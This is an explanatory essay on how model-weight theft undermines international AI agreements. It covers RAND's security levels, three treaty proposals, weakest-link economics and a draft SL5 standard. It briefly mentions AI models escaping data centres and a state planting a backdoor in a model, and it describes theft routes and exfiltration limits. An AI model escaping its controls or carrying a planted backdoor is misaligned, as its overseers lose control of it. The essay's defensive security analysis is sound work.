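# Weakest-Link Security in an International AI Agreement

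## What an AI agreement loses when model weights are stolen

Several research groups have proposed international agreements under which states would limit the development of dangerous artificial intelligence, much as arms control treaties limit weapons. The proposals differ in strictness, but under all of them some powerful AI models would still exist and run. A trained model is a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. According to the weakest-link argument, if one theft is enough to give a restricted capability to a state or group that ignores the limits, the agreement protects its members only as well as the least secure company or government protects its copy of such a file.

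The strictest proposals come from people who fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on track to make such a system safe before they build it, and that human extinction is a plausible result. Other supporters worry more about cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the case for international action is much the same for both groups. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects three reasons from the literature: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes several countries; the harms cross borders; and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. Theft illustrates the second reason,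 since a hidden programme in one country can use weights stolen from another.

### Weights, and why one copy is enough

A modern AI model gets its behaviour from an automated training process rather than from code that programmers write line by line. The process adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers, until the model performs well. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. The software around them is short by comparison, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is called inference.

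DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has 671 billion weights at about one byte each, so the whole model takes up some 700 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A model needs roughly two operations per active weight to produce one token, which is a word or a piece of one. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights at a time, so it needs some 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. The training run therefore used as much computation as writing more than 50 trillion tokens. A thief needs only the computation to run the model, and also avoids the failed experiments, the data collection and the salaries, none of which the FLOP figure includes. The stolen file does not provide the chips to run the model or the know-how to build its successor.

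Nobody can be confident of recovering stolen weights, because police who seize one drive cannot tell whether it holds the only stolen copy. The owner may never even learn of the theft. An inspector can find that plutonium is missing by weighing the stock, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The developer cannot switch off the stolen copy, because it runs on the thief's chips and does not need to contact anyone. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw and withdraws the model from its customers, the thief can still use it. Encryption helps up to a point, since an encrypted file is useless without its key, but the weights must be readable somewhere while the model is running.

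In ordinary competition, the loss from a stolen model shrinks as rivals release better ones. Under an agreement that holds back progress, it shrinks much less. If all the parties (the states that have joined) stop at a certain level, a model stolen at that level stays a frontier model, one that matches the most capable in existence, for as long as the agreement lasts.

### RAND's five security levels

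Discussions of how well a company guards its weights nearly always use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough means of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
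| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure behind them |
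| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for an international agreement, because SL3 is meant to stop criminals and SL4 is meant to stop governments. A developer at SL3 may be well protected by commercial standards and still be vulnerable to a fairly routine operation by a foreign intelligence service. Even SL5, the highest level, does not guarantee security, since RAND defines it as protection that could plausibly stop most top-priority state operations.

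The scale is also slightly dated, though its levels are still the common vocabulary. Its headcounts assume human hackers, and AI tools that find software flaws have since let attackers do more with the same budget.

### Leaks that are not thefts of weights

SL1 to SL5 measure the protection of weights, and a capability can get out by other routes.

Algorithmic secrets are the methods and know-how for building models. An engineer who changes employers carries many of them in memory, so they can't all be locked away. Anyone who obtains them must still carry out a training run, which inspectors under most proposed agreements would be watching for, whereas stolen weights remove the need for the original training run. Leaked secrets do their damage more slowly. Better methods yield a more capable model from the same amount of computation, so a covert project (a hidden programme run in breach of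 the agreement) can manage with fewer chips.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires access to the stronger model, which paying customers have, but not to its weights. The stronger model's developer could therefore meet SL5 and still have its model's capabilities copied. Unlike the defences against weight theft, those against distillation consist mostly of monitoring and limiting what customers do.

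Developers can also publish a model's weights themselves. Open release is as irreversible as theft, and it has already happened on a large scale. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, and so is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Any agreement would begin with models like these already on private drives around the world. Security can therefore protect only the lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight model.

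### Three proposed agreements

How much there is to steal depends on what the agreement leaves in existence, and three detailed proposals differ a good deal on this.

The strictest proposal is by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones, check what they are used for, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. The halt might last decades, but it would apply only to new training, and current AI would stay in use. The models available to steal would be those that existed on the day of signing, including some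 trained with far more computation than the new limit allows. That stock would not grow much, but somebody would have to guard it throughout the halt. The proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt on others, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. A theft could reduce either period to nearly nothing.

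*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes slowing AI development and then continuing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor who speaks only for himself, outlines the plan. The United States and China take joint control of the chip supply and move nearly all chips into licensed data centres that each side can audit. Existing companies keep training models there under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top human geniuses and spend roughly ten years using those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe. The best weights available to steal therefore become more valuable every year until the pause, when they are far more capable than anything that would exist under MIRI's halt. The plan relies on very strong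 physical security. Guards search people for USB drives as they enter and leave, and the data centres' outgoing connections are so slow that sending the weights out would take decades. These measures are mainly meant to keep the AIs from escaping, but they also prevent theft.

The claim about slow connections implies a very low limit on outgoing data. Sending two terabytes over twenty years means an entire site can send only about three kilobytes, or some 500 words, a second. Either the files of the 2030s are far larger than two terabytes, or most of what the models produce never leaves the site, which would be hard to reconcile with the plan's promise that everyone in the world can use them.

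Scholefield and colleagues made the mildest of the three proposals in a March 2025 paper from the Existential Risk Observatory. Their conditional AI safety treaty sets a compute threshold and permits development above it, subject to rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's governance and its information security. An international network of AI safety institutes (bodies that test models, mostly set up by governments) could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Existing models would remain and stronger ones would join them whenever they passed, so the models available to steal would keep getting more capable, with no fixed limit. Auditing information security would help, but the same paper describes the testing of models as an immature science that cannot give total confidence in a model's safety. Testing a model with its developer's safeguards in place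 also does not establish what it could do in someone else's hands.

### Where negotiations stand in December 2026

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development or obliges either of them to protect model weights. They have only an agreement to talk, a channel for emergencies and a statement of principle about military use.

The first two date from President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a communication channel for AI incidents. It was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. Whether a theft of weights would count is an important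 open question, because other parties can only react to a theft they know about. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as having no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue there would cover shared testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump told NBC that both sides wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to a second-hand summary of the interview in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders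 had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how this would work.

The politics do not suggest that a cap is close. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

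Older instruments exist outside the bilateral talks, including the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process. Scholefield and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025 and found that many such initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

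### From a theft to a head start

Suppose country A signed an agreement like MIRI's. Its leading developer stops all training above 10²⁴ FLOP and opens its data centres to monitoring. The developer keeps running the best model it had on the day of signing, which took, say, 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a hundred times the new limit. For three years, A complies with the agreement and inspectors find no violations at its sites.

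Then a technician at a cloud company that hosts the model copies the weights and sells them to country B. B has also signed the agreement, but it is violating it by keeping a thousand advanced chips in a building the inspectors have not found. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 delivers in practice, training an equal model on those chips would have taken 10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years. In that time, somebody might have noticed the electricity use, or an engineer might have revealed the project.

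B can have the stolen model running within days, and its engineers start from A's best model, at the level where everyone else agreed to stop. A has kept every limit on training and may not know about the theft. The inspectors' records for A's chips are accurate and show no violation. The other parties are still holding back because they assume a covert project would have years of training ahead of it.

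## The argument that the least secure holder sets everyone's protection

Country B never had to defeat the security of A's leading developer. A cloud company had a copy of the same model, and one technician there was enough. A real agreement would leave many such copies in existence. Call any company, state, cloud host or contractor with a usable copy of a frontier model's weights a holder. Call any state or group that does what the agreement forbids a defector, whether it is a party cheating in secret or an outsider. The weakest-link argument then has four premises and a conclusion:

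1. Several holders have copies of models with a capability that the parties want to keep from defectors.
2. Whoever steals one copy has the capability, and nobody can take it back.
3. A thief can choose which holder to attack.
4. Once a defector has the capability, the agreement no longer protects its members from it.

Therefore, the agreement protects its members only as well as the least secure holder protects its copy.

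The works that supply these premises do not combine them into one argument. Most focus on the second premise, including *Lock Down the Labs*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that holders' security varies across the industry. The idea that attackers look for a soft target is older than AI. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) gives the example of terrorists who board a plane in a country with weak airport security.

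The claim that a theft defeats the agreement has the least support. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats an agreement as a game in which either side can defect and restart the race. In that game, an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds least to a side's chance of winning. A stolen frontier model would raise that chance, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that theft could erase years of technological advantage. Theft would also undermine inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining weights to a few data centres so that inspectors can monitor inference, and they could not monitor a stolen copy running elsewhere. But a defector with few chips might gain little from the theft, so a theft could weaken the agreement without defeating it.

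Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, comes close to this conclusion. According to the framework, certain safety measures lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly to frontier models that reach critical capabilities. The weakest-link argument extends this general point about developers' precautions to states and to theft.

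Read literally, the conclusion puts an upper limit on everyone's protection. If the least secure holder has a 30 percent chance of having its copy stolen this year, the chance that some holder's copy is stolen is at least 30 percent, however the thieves behave. People often take the conclusion to mean that improvements elsewhere are useless until the weakest holder improves, but whether that stronger claim is true depends on how the thieves behave.

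### Hirshleifer's island

The stronger claim comes from the economics of public goods, which are benefits that a whole group shares, such as flood protection. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that there are other possibilities. If x₁ to xₙ are the members' contributions and X is the amount that everyone enjoys, the three main rules are:

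- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- **Weakest link:** X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- **Best shot:** X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good was Anarchia, an imaginary island without a government. Each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its stretch of coast. The island is flat, so if the sea comes over the lowest dike, it floods everyone. The search for a covert project is closer to a best-shot good, because one intelligence service that finds it can tell the rest.

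Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. Islanders who neglect their own dikes can't rely on their neighbours' dikes for protection, so they gain little by leaving the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed the ranking experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). If AI security worked like the dikes, this result would be encouraging for an agreement.

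The minimum rule fits the island because a storm raises the water to the same height against every dike. If the lowest dike holds, the higher ones hold too. Theft is different because luck affects each attempt separately. The least secure holder may go a year without being robbed while a thief robs a more secure one.

### One attempt or many

Let p be the chance that a serious attempt on a given holder succeeds within a year. A thief who can afford only one attempt, and who knows which holder is the easiest to rob, produces a risk of

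risk = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

This is the minimum rule stated in terms of risk instead of protection. Improving security at any holder except the weakest changes nothing, and improving it at the weakest helps only until another holder becomes the easiest target. Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002) describes a similar effect among houses, where a burglar alarm with a sign outside sends the thief to a neighbour. The alarm's owner is then safe, but a holder that diverts a thief to another holder is still at risk, because the stolen capability threatens all the parties regardless of whose copy it was.

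A large intelligence service can make more than one attempt. Suppose it tries every holder, and success against one has no bearing on success against another. The parties avoid a theft only if every attempt fails, so

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In an invented example, five holders have yearly theft risks of 2, 2, 2, 5 and 30 percent. The chance that all five keep their copies is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.626, which leaves a 37.4 percent chance of at least one theft. The table compares the two thieves in this case and several others.

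| Holders | Risk if the thief makes one attempt, on the easiest target | Risk if the thief tries every holder |
|---|---|---|
| Five, at 2, 2, 2, 5 and 30 percent | 30% | 37.4% |
| The same five, after the four strongest halve their risks | 30% | 33.8% |
| The same five, after the weakest goes from 30 to 5 percent | 5% | 15.1% |
| Ten, at 5 percent each | 5% | 40.1% |
| Ten, after one of them becomes perfectly secure | 5% | 37.0% |
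| Three, at 5 percent each | 5% | 14.3% |

In the group of five, fixing the weakest holder is good advice against both thieves. Against the persistent thief, cutting the weakest holder's risk to 5 percent lowers the total risk by more than 22 percentage points. Halving the risk at the four well-protected holders lowers it by less than four points and would probably be expensive.

The weakest holder matters mostly because it has so much risk to remove. Against the persistent thief, cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by about 0.89 points, while the same cut at one of the 2 percent holders lowers it by about 0.64, so the advantage per point is modest. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* mentions intermediate rules in which every contribution counts but the smallest ones get more weight. Theft by a persistent attacker follows such a rule,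 and with these figures it is closer to the sum than to the minimum.

### When there is no weakest holder to fix

The weakest-link advice fails in the group of ten. Every holder there has the same risk of only 5 percent, yet the chance of at least one theft is 40.1 percent, higher than in the group with the 30 percent holder. Making one of the ten perfectly secure would lower the total to 37.0 percent. Reducing the number of holders from ten to three would cut it to 14.3 percent without improving anyone's security. Against a thief with a single attempt, the risk is 5 percent in all three cases, so anyone who relies on the minimum rule will overlook the number of holders.

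The risk of theft also accumulates over the life of an agreement. At 15.1 percent a year, the improved group of five has an 80 percent chance of suffering a theft within ten years. Three holders with a yearly risk of 5 percent each have a 79 percent chance. To keep their combined ten-year risk below 10 percent, each of the three would need a yearly risk of about 0.35 percent. If the risks stayed constant, even a small group of holders with quite good security would probably lose a copy over the decades that MIRI's halt might last.

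Attackers may try harder when the prize is worth more. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* includes a simple contest between a defender and an attacker, in which each compares the cost of another unit of effort with the value of winning. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to value, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. A stolen model keeps its value for longer under an agreement that stops progress, so the agreement could turn a contest that the defender was winning into one in which the attacker doesn't give up.

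### Unequal models and shared flaws

So far, all the holders have had equally capable models. If their models differ, the least secure holder may not be the most important one to protect. Suppose the 30 percent holder in the group of five has a model no better than one that anybody can download. A theft from that holder gives a defector nothing new. The other four together have a risk of 10.6 percent, and the parties would do better to spend their money on protecting those four.

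A thief with one attempt would also weigh the chance of success against the model's value. A 5 percent chance at a model worth 100 to the thief is better than a 30 percent chance at one worth 10. The weakest-link argument therefore has to be about a particular capability. Only holders whose models have at least that capability count toward the risk that a defector obtains it, so the weakest holder can be different for an old model than for the newest one.

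Shared suppliers also complicate the calculation, because one flaw in a component that several holders depend on can expose them all. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists a company's purchased equipment and services, the outside code in its software, and vendors with access to its information as routes for an attack. Nevo recommends that the US government map AI supply chains and look for components with only one source.

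If ten holders each have a 3 percent risk of their own, plus a 2 percent risk that a thief finds a flaw in a product they all use, each holder's total risk is still about 5 percent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97¹⁰, or 27.7 percent, compared with 40.1 percent when all the risks were separate. For the same risk per holder, a shared flaw makes it less likely that anyone loses a copy, because it exposes all the holders at the same time. But no holder can remove the shared 2 percent by improving its own defences, and reducing the number of holders does not remove it either. A thief who finds the flaw can also go straight to the most capable model. The product's supplier may then be the weakest link, even if it has never had a copy of any weights.

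### Why holders spend too little on security

A holder pays for its own security, but others share the benefit. Varian worked out how this affects effort under each of Hirshleifer's rules. In his model, two agents each choose an effort x at a cost of c per unit, and each receives a value v if the system works. The probability P that it works rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. An agent acting alone adds effort until any more would cost more than it returns. This happens when v × P′(x) = c, where P′(x) is the rate at which the probability rises with effort.

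When a system's reliability depends on the sum of two agents' efforts, the agent with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free rides. Under the weakest-link rule, reliability depends on the lower of the two efforts, so neither agent has a reason to do more than the other. They can settle at any equal level of effort, from zero up to the level the less motivated agent would choose alone. Even in the best of these outcomes, the agent with the lower ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability.

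If P = 1 − e⁻ˣ, each unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, and an agent acting alone accepts a risk of c/v. A developer that would lose 100 from a theft and pays 5 per unit of effort would choose a risk of 5 percent. A cloud host that pays the same but would lose only 20 would choose 25 percent. If a theft from either hurts both, and the thief goes for the easier target, both end up with a risk of 25 percent. The best level for the pair is (5 + 5) ÷ (100 + 20), or 8.3 percent. Moving to that level would benefit the developer by about 11 and cost the host about 2, so the developer could pay the host to improve and still gain, which is the economic basis for helping weaker parties.

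Adding holders makes this worse only if the holders differ. Varian found that identical agents under the weakest-link rule can reach the best level on their own, whatever their number. If costs vary, reliability tends to fall as the group grows, because each new member may have the highest cost. The states in a larger agreement will probably differ more.

Varian shows that strict liability, which would make a careless holder pay for every loss, does not in general produce the right effort in the weakest-link case, but a standard of due care can. Anyone below the standard pays for the damage, and anyone who meets it owes nothing. If the standard is set at the efficient level, neither agent gains by falling short while the other complies. Courts can apply such a rule to companies, but between states somebody would have to set the standard and judge who had missed it.

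Kunreuther and Heal studied a case closer to that of the thief who tries everyone. Two airlines must each decide whether to screen their own passengers' checked bags. Screening costs 95 and removes a 10 percent risk of a bomb that would cause a loss of 1,000. An airline also faces a 20 percent risk from a transferred bag if the other airline does not screen.

If the other airline screens, screening costs 95 and saves an expected 100, so it is worthwhile. If the other does not, a bomb may still arrive on a transferred bag, so screening saves only 80. Each airline therefore does best to do what the other does. Each loses 95 if both screen and 280 if neither does, but an airline that screens alone loses 295.

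The problem is more severe in a computer network, where an intruder can use one machine to reach all the others. In Kunreuther and Heal's formula for that case, with the same probabilities and losses, protecting one machine among ten is worth only about 13 if the other nine are unprotected. As the network grows, the value approaches zero. A developer considering an expensive security upgrade faces a similar calculation if other developers hold equally capable models with weaker defences, because the upgrade may do little more than lead a thief to steal one of those models instead.

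The comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because a developer has its own reasons to avoid a theft. A rival with the stolen model could take its customers. Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but gives two reasons why they still invest less in security than society needs. The first is that they bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign government plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, for example, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. The second is that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. An agreement that slowed the race would weaken this competitive pressure, but companies would still not bear all the harm from a theft.

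### Experiments with the minimum rule

A large group may fail to reach an outcome even when every member wants it and has the means to achieve it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested the minimum rule on undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design and gives the figures. Students in groups of 14 to 16 repeatedly chose a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort, without talking to each other. In each round, a student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own number.

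Each student earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. The students had no conflict of interest, since each earned the most when all chose 7, and nobody could then gain by choosing another number.

Even so, 72 percent of the students had dropped to the lowest number, 1, within ten rounds, and it was the most common choice in the tenth round in every session. The students evidently understood the game, because when the experimenters made high numbers free, 96 percent of them reached 7 by the fifth round. Once high numbers cost money again, 84 percent fell to 1 within five rounds, so their earlier success had not given them enough confidence in each other.

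Pairs did much better when the same two people stayed together. In those pairs, 90 percent reached 7 within seven rounds, under the same payments. When the experimenters formed new pairs for every round, the choices showed no clear trend.

Crawford attributes the collapse to players' uncertainty about what the others will do, and the arithmetic resembles that of the thief who tries every holder. Suppose each of the other players picks 7 with a probability of 95 percent and 1 otherwise. In a pair, choosing 7 earns $1.24 on average, far more than the 70 cents guaranteed by choosing 1. In a group of 16, the chance that all fifteen others pick 7 is only 46 percent, so choosing 7 earns about 66 cents on average, less than the safe choice, even though almost everyone is cooperating.

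These results seem to contradict those of Harrison and Hirshleifer, who found little free riding under the weakest-link rule. This may be partly because their participants moved in sequence. In Varian's model, if one agent moves first and the other sees its choice, only the best of the possible outcomes remains, because the first agent knows that the second will match it. Group size also matters. According to Riedl and colleagues, the early experiments showed substantial coordination on the best outcome only in groups of two.

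Researchers have since found many ways to improve the results. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the experiments in *When and Why?* and found that high effort becomes more common when it costs less, when players can announce their intentions, and when they can observe what others have done. Starting with a small group and adding members slowly also helps, as long as the newcomers know the group's record. Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Riedl and colleagues were less impressed by the same kind of evidence, and wrote that stable, fully efficient outcomes were still virtually absent in groups of more than seven.

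In their own experiment, groups of 8 or 24 people played the Texas game for 30 rounds. In some groups, players could choose their partners, and two people interacted only if both agreed. Each player's result then depended on the lowest number among their partners, and having more partners meant higher earnings. In the groups of eight, the average effort was 6.85 with partner choice and 4.00 without it, and the average minimum was 6.27 with it and 2.93 without. Nine of the ten groups of eight with partner choice reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. The groups of 24 also reached full effort when players could choose partners, but never when they couldn't.

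Exclusion was the deciding factor. Players excluded a partner in 38.5 percent of cases where the partner had contributed less than they had and was the lowest contributor in their circle, compared with 0.6 percent of cases where the partner had contributed at least as much as they had. Most of the excluded low contributors then raised their effort and asked to come back, and over time exclusion became unnecessary.

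For an AI agreement, the results on fixed pairs are mildly encouraging if the main bargain is between the United States and China, which deal with each other repeatedly and can talk. The companies, hosts and contractors that hold the weights are more like the large groups. But all the students learned the lowest number after every round, whereas a holder may not know how well the others protect their copies, or even that a theft has occurred.

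Exclusion is harder to apply to an AI agreement. Kunreuther and Heal suggested a similar measure for airlines, whose trade association could require screening and let members refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't comply. A refused bag can't blow up the plane, just as an excluded player can't lower anyone's earnings by choosing 1. But a state expelled from an AI agreement keeps the weights it already has, and a thief can still steal them. Exclusion protects the others only if it happens before the state has a copy, for instance when developers refuse to place their models in data centres with poor security.

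## The case for a common security floor

A developer that refuses to place its models in poorly protected data centres is at a disadvantage, because less careful rivals can still use these cheaper facilities. An international agreement that made every holder of a model meet the same minimum level of protection, or security floor, would remove this disadvantage. Under such an agreement, the cloud company whose technician sold A's model to B would have had the same duties as A's leading developer.

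### How a floor changes the incentives

Suppose strong security costs a developer 20 a year and saves it 35 in expected losses from theft, so it is worth buying. But security also slows research. If the delay costs the developer 30 in sales to a rival without strong security, the total cost rises to 50, and the developer does better to skip it too. If an agreement requires strong security of both, neither loses sales to the other, and the cost falls back to 20.

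Removing that penalty would still leave the gap that Nevo described between a company's own losses and everyone else's. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, also predicts that this gap will cause underinvestment. An agreement can close the gap by basing the floor on the harm a theft would do to all the parties, much like Varian's standard of due care. If somebody can check compliance, holders would also know what to expect of each other, which the students in the Texas experiment never did.

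A floor lowers the risk even when no holder is weaker than the rest. If it brought the earlier group of ten holders from 5 percent each down to 2 percent, the yearly chance of at least one theft would fall from 40.1 to 18.3 percent. For the group of five with one holder at 30 percent, the same floor would cut that chance from 37.4 to 9.6 percent. But five holders at 2 percent would still have a 64 percent chance of losing a copy within ten years, so a floor has to be very high to protect a long agreement by itself.

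Some protections have to be built into AI chips, and a chip company has little reason to redesign its products for one cautious customer. If a common floor meant that every buyer of frontier hardware needed the same features, the company would have a market for them. Timing matters too, because security is cheaper to include in a new data centre than to add later. IAPS warns that the many data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

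### What the three proposals require

The conditional treaty comes closest to an explicit floor. Scholefield and colleagues would require security audits for developers of models above the compute threshold, and suggest that accredited private bodies could conduct them. Such audits are routine in other dangerous industries; American nuclear power plants, for example, are inspected for compliance with cybersecurity rules. But the treaty specifies no security level, so auditors would have no set standard to apply. The audit requirement also falls on developers. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computation those customers use, but the requirement does not extend to the weights the providers host.

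The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has fifteen articles, and none of them sets a minimum standard for how holders protect their model weights. Its security clauses mostly cover information that inspectors obtain. It would forbid inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility, and would require the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates the inspections, to maintain "robust security practices". The agency could also demand copies of models whose training it monitors, including the finished versions. It would then hold weights itself, although mostly for models below the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

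This gap follows from the draft's focus on training. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. If that is right, a stolen copy of an existing model is a limited danger. They add that once someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well. Weight security therefore becomes harder to leave out the longer development continues before an agreement.

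A floor would fit into the draft with little rewriting. The draft would already require parties to move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could also check locks and network cables. It would also let the agency limit the bandwidth between chips and the rest of a data centre. That limit is meant to distinguish inference from forbidden training, but a slow connection would also hinder a thief.

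Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts, has the strongest security requirement. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and throughout that time it requires model weights to be secure against attacks by states. This floor does not cover algorithmic secrets. The plan favors publishing most of them, on the view that public scrutiny of AI development is worth the help this gives to covert projects.

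### What a floor could contain

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, is the fullest attempt to write down such a high floor. The task force is a non-profit group founded in March 2025, and about a hundred people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, take part in its technical work. It wants those companies to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

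The draft puts protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. All work that reads the weights directly, including training and inference, happens in an enclave, where only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run. Researchers work on the wider network and send requests to the enclaves. Experiments that the AI models design also run outside the enclaves, in confined environments, to keep untested code away from the weights.

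Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to let answers out but not the model, whose weights are far larger than its useful output. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation set the limit. The table shows the consequences of this choice for a two-terabyte model, assuming each user receives 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send out the weights | Users served at once |
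|---|---|---|
| 200 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 1,000,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5,000 |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 50 |

A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size needs a quarter of the time. The limit therefore suits a company whose best model mostly does research inside the facility, which is the main use the draft is meant for. It would work poorly for a public chatbot, and the draft's ban on outside connections would also stop a company from selling online access to a protected model. If MIRI's agreement or Plan A adopted this draft as its floor, it would need other rules for models that serve the public.

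Transfers between enclaves that exceed the limit must be made on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this could rule out training a single model across several sites. Links between buildings on the wider network need two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. This directly addresses the problem of shared suppliers, at least for encryption devices.

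The draft's building standards borrow from the rules for rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence. The protected areas have no wireless devices, and their entrances have two interlocking doors to prevent anyone from slipping in behind another person. Shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off, which attackers can sometimes use to reconstruct secrets.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels according to their access. Everyone completes a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and people in the top two levels are also interviewed. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present, so the technician in the earlier example would have needed an accomplice.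 However, companies can't consult the records that governments use for clearances, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5.

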